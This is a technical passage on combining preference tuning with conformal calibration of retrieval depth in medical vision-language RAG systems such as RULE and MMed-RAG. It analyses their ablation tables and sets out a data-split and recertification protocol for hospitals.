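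Better decisions about when to retrieve would not by themselves replace preference tuning. Even though MMed-RAG retrieves every time, on IU-Xray and Harvard-FairVLMed it exceeds the estimated accuracy of an untuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 that used the reports only when they helped. On MIMIC-CXR it is about three points below that estimate.

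## Using tuning and calibration together

RULE tunes the model against over-reliance and calibrates $k$, the number of retrieved reports. Xia and colleagues measured the effect of each step alone and of both together. The table gives accuracy in percent on yes/no questions.

| System | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, no retrieval | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
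| Plain retrieval | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Calibrated $k$ | 78.62 | 80.61 | 76.54 |
| Tuning, plain retrieval | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Tuning and calibrated $k$ | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

Tuning improved on plain retrieval more than calibration did on every dataset, and combining the two did best. On Harvard-FairVLMed and MIMIC-CXR, the combination gained less than the sum of the separate gains. On MIMIC-CXR, for example, it gained 16.6 points, while the separate gains add up to 22.0. This makes sense because both steps target the same errors. A better $k$ puts fewer misleading reports in the prompt, and tuning makes the model less likely to follow them.

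Calibration alone did little more than undo the harm of retrieval on MIMIC-CXR. Plain retrieval lowered the score by 8.4 points and calibrating $k$ raised it by 9.2, which left the system 0.75 points above the model without retrieval. This difference amounts to 26 of 3,470 questions and could be due to chance.

The ablation omits ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, so it cannot show whether preference pairs were necessary. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (2026) tested nine variants of DPO on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. DPO reduced severe hallucinations, but its gains over supervised fine-tuning were inconsistent.

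### Comparison with decoding methods

Xia and colleagues also tested five decoding methods on the untuned model without retrieval. RULE leads the best of them by 9.8 points on IU-Xray, 6.2 on Harvard-FairVLMed and 1.4 on MIMIC-CXR. The MIMIC-CXR lead amounts to 48 questions, or about one and a half standard errors if the two systems' answers are independent.

Apart from RULE, the best method on MIMIC-CXR was greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Its accuracy of 82.54% is higher than that of either calibrated $k$ alone or tuning with plain retrieval. Switching to greedy decoding alone would have achieved more than four fifths of RULE's gain on that dataset. A fairer ablation would use greedy decoding in every row.

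MMed-RAG reports the greedy scores for Harvard-FairVLMed and MIMIC-CXR the other way round, which would change RULE's leads to 4.6 and 2.4 points. Some of RULE's own scores also conflict. On Harvard-FairVLMed, its precision of 93.57% and recall of 96.69% imply that at most 10% of answers were wrong, but its accuracy of 87.12% implies that about 13% were. Differences of a point or two in these tables are therefore weak evidence.

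### The 47.4% headline

The longer version of RULE reports a 47.4% improvement. This matches, to within rounding, the average of two relative gains, 20.8% in accuracy on yes/no questions and 74.1% on written reports, where the mean of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR rose from 11.9 to 20.6.

The paper also gives 47.4% as RULE's accuracy lead over MedVInT, another medical model, although the printed accuracies work out to 47.7%.

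The larger of the two gains is in scores that measure shared wording rather than correct diagnosis. RULE retrieves reports from the same dataset as the reference reports, so a model that copies stock phrases from the retrieved reports will score higher even if the findings belong to another patient. The starting scores were also low, which makes relative gains look large. For example, BLEU on IU-Xray rose from 9.64 to 27.53, an increase of 186%. Kontogeorgis and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.27, between BLEU and radiologists' verdicts. The accuracy gain is easier to interpret, since the share of wrong yes/no answers fell by about half, from 28.6% to 13.7%.

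### Why tuning voids an earlier certificate

A certificate applies to a whole system, which consists of the model, the prompt, the retriever, the archive of reports and $k$. When the prompt, retriever and archive are fixed, the risk is $R(\theta, k)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Learn-then-Test takes a trained model and tests only the settings applied to it after training. If a hospital certifies that $R(\theta_0, 5) \le 15\%$ and then tunes the model, changing $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, it has no bound on $R(\theta_1, 5)$, the risk of the system it will use.

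Tuning usually lowers the risk but can raise it. When Xia and colleagues trained on a mixture of captions and questions, accuracy on IU-Xray was 76.33%, compared with 77.15% for plain retrieval without tuning. Tuning can also change how much the choice of $k$ matters. On Harvard-FairVLMed, calibrating $k$ gained 14.4 points before tuning but only 2.3 afterward.

Calibrating after tuning is not enough if the hospital uses the same patients for both. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues adapted and calibrated image classifiers on the same cases. Adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points, but the classifiers failed to meet their error limit. Kotte's general condition is that the hospital must fix the confidence score independently of the calibration sample, for example by training it on separate data.

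The retriever matters as much as the model. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a small text-only system that retrieves a passage, answers a question from it, checks the answer against the passage and then accepts or withholds it. The experiment added distracting passages to make retrieval harder, while unsupported answers could still look confident. The risk among accepted answers was 12.2% when calibration was based only on the final answer, and about 1% when it also included retrieval.

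### What RULE's algorithm leaves out

The paper explains how to calibrate $k$ before it explains preference tuning. The printed algorithm has a training stage, which collects the pairs and tunes the model, and an inference stage, which uses the calibrated $k$. The algorithm doesn't include the calibration step, so $k$ could have been calibrated on the original model before tuning or on the tuned model afterwards. The certificate can be valid for the final system only if calibration came after tuning.

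The algorithm also does not specify how many reports Xia and colleagues gave the model when they collected the pairs. If that number differed from the calibrated $k$, the model learned to resist a different amount of retrieved text than it later received.

They used separate data for the retriever, the preference pairs and the calibration of $k$. But they tuned all hyperparameters by cross-validation and do not specify which cases they used for this. If these included the calibration cases, those cases had already influenced the model.

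### A protocol for 1,500 patients

A hospital can combine the two methods validly if it finishes all training before it looks at the calibration results. Suppose it has 1,500 labelled patients, with about five yes/no questions each. It could divide them as follows:

| Part | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever training | 300 | Match images with their reports |
| Preference data | 400 | 320 for training pairs, 80 for choosing β, when to stop training and the order of the candidates |
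| Calibration | 600 | Certify $k$ |
| Test | 200 | Check the finished system once |

Each patient belongs to only one part, and the archive contains no reports about calibration or test patients. Three hundred patients is a small number for a retriever, since RULE used at least 1,035 image–report pairs. But this step needs only images and their reports, so the hospital can add patients who have no labelled questions.

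The 320 patients used for training pairs provide about 1,600 questions. If reports mislead the model as often as they did when Xia and colleagues collected their pairs, these questions would yield 350 to 580 pairs in which the report misled the model. The hospital should also include pairs in which the report helped, so that the model does not learn to disregard all retrieved reports.

It then proceeds in this order:

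1. **Tune.** Train the retriever, build the archive, collect the pairs and tune the model.
2. **Freeze.** Fix the model, prompt, decoding method, retriever and archive, and record their versions. *RAGWarrant* (2026), a paper on approving changes to retrieval systems, lists changeable code and unpinned data among the reasons why results may not be reproducible.
3. **Commit.** Write down α, δ, the candidate values of $k$, their order and the formula for the p-value.
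4. **Certify.** Run the frozen system on one randomly drawn question per calibration patient, so that the answers are independent, and test the candidates.
5. **Check.** Choose one accepted $k$ and run the system once on the test patients, again with one question each.

Suppose the hospital chooses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05 and uses exact binomial p-values. Based on data from the 80 development patients, it tests $k$ in the order 5, 3, 10, 1, 0. With 600 answers, a candidate passes if it has at most 75 errors (12.5%).

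| $k$, in test order | Wrong answers out of 600 | Observed error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 11.0% | 0.003 | Accepted |
| 3 | 72 | 12.0% | 0.020 | Accepted |
| 10 | 79 | 13.2% | 0.11 | Fails, testing stops |
| 1 | 84 | 14.0% | – | Not reached |
| 0 | 110 | 18.3% | – | Not reached |

The accepted set is {3, 5}, and the 15% limit covers both values.

Suppose the hospital chooses 5 and the model gets 25 of the 200 test questions wrong, or 12.5%. The hospital should report this error rate together with α, δ, the candidates, their order and the accepted set. If no candidate had passed, it should report that instead. *BalanceRAG* (2026), which certifies the error of an entire text retrieval system, marks such cases as infeasible in its results.

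The test set can reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as patients who appear in two parts of the data, but 200 answers give only a rough estimate of the error rate. A test error rate of 16% would not contradict the certificate, because a system with a true error rate of 15% would do at least that badly more than a third of the time. The same system would reach 22% or higher less than 1% of the time, so the hospital should investigate a result of 22%. If it then retunes the model, it needs new test patients, because the old ones have influenced the design.

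### Whether tuning is worth the labels

If the hospital skipped tuning, it could move the 400 preference patients into the calibration set, for a total of 1,000. The highest passing error would then rise from 12.5% to 13.1%. Tuning is therefore the better use of these patients if it lowers the true error rate by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In RULE's ablation, tuning lowered the error with calibrated $k$ by 6.5 to 9.2 points.

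The choice is less clear for a stronger model such as Lingshu-7B, because its accuracy on radiology questions barely changed when Chen and colleagues applied RULE to it.

The hospital can also keep the untuned model as a fallback by testing both versions on the calibration patients. It could test one sequence of $k$ values for each model and give each sequence half of δ. The highest error rate that passes would then be 12.0% instead of 12.5%, and both accepted values in the example would still pass. The procedure is valid because the hospital fixed both models before calibration.

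A good system is also more likely to pass when the hospital uses more calibration patients. If the true error rate at the first candidate is 11%, the hospital has an 89% chance of certifying it with 600 patients but a 62% chance with 300. If the true rate is 12%, the chance with 600 patients falls to 67%.

### When to calibrate again

Some changes only require the hospital to rerun the old calibration cases, but others require new labelled ones.

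| Change | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|
| Switching between accepted values of $k$ | Nothing |
| Further tuning or a new model version | Rerun the calibration cases and repeat the test |
| New prompt or decoding method | The same |
| New retriever, or reports added to or removed from the archive | The same |
| New scanner, different mix of patients or new kinds of question | Collect and label new calibration cases |
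| New definition of an error | Relabel the calibration cases and repeat the test |

Rerunning old cases is valid only if they were not used to design the change. If the hospital rewrites the prompt to fix errors it found in the calibration cases, the system will do better on those patients than on new ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which concerns text classifiers that trigger actions, recommends the safer course of collecting a new calibration set after every update to the model that computes the scores.

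Frequent updates also raise the chance of issuing a wrong certificate. With twelve monthly updates at δ = 5%, the chance that at least one certificate in the year is wrong could reach 60%. To limit that chance to 5%, the hospital could divide δ by twelve. With 600 calibration patients and one candidate per update, the highest passing error would then fall from 12.5% to 11.2%.

Without labels, a hospital may not notice that an old threshold has stopped working. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) studied systems that outline objects in pictures and name them from a list. After the list grew, a reused threshold exceeded its error target in 12 of 15 combinations. The sets of possible names also grew, but by only 14% to 40% of what the target required, and they grew even more under a method whose threshold was still valid, so detecting the higher risk required newly labelled images.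 Adding reports to an archive is a different kind of change, but the hospital would still need to check answers against labels, because a model's answers can sound as confident as before when it copies a false finding.
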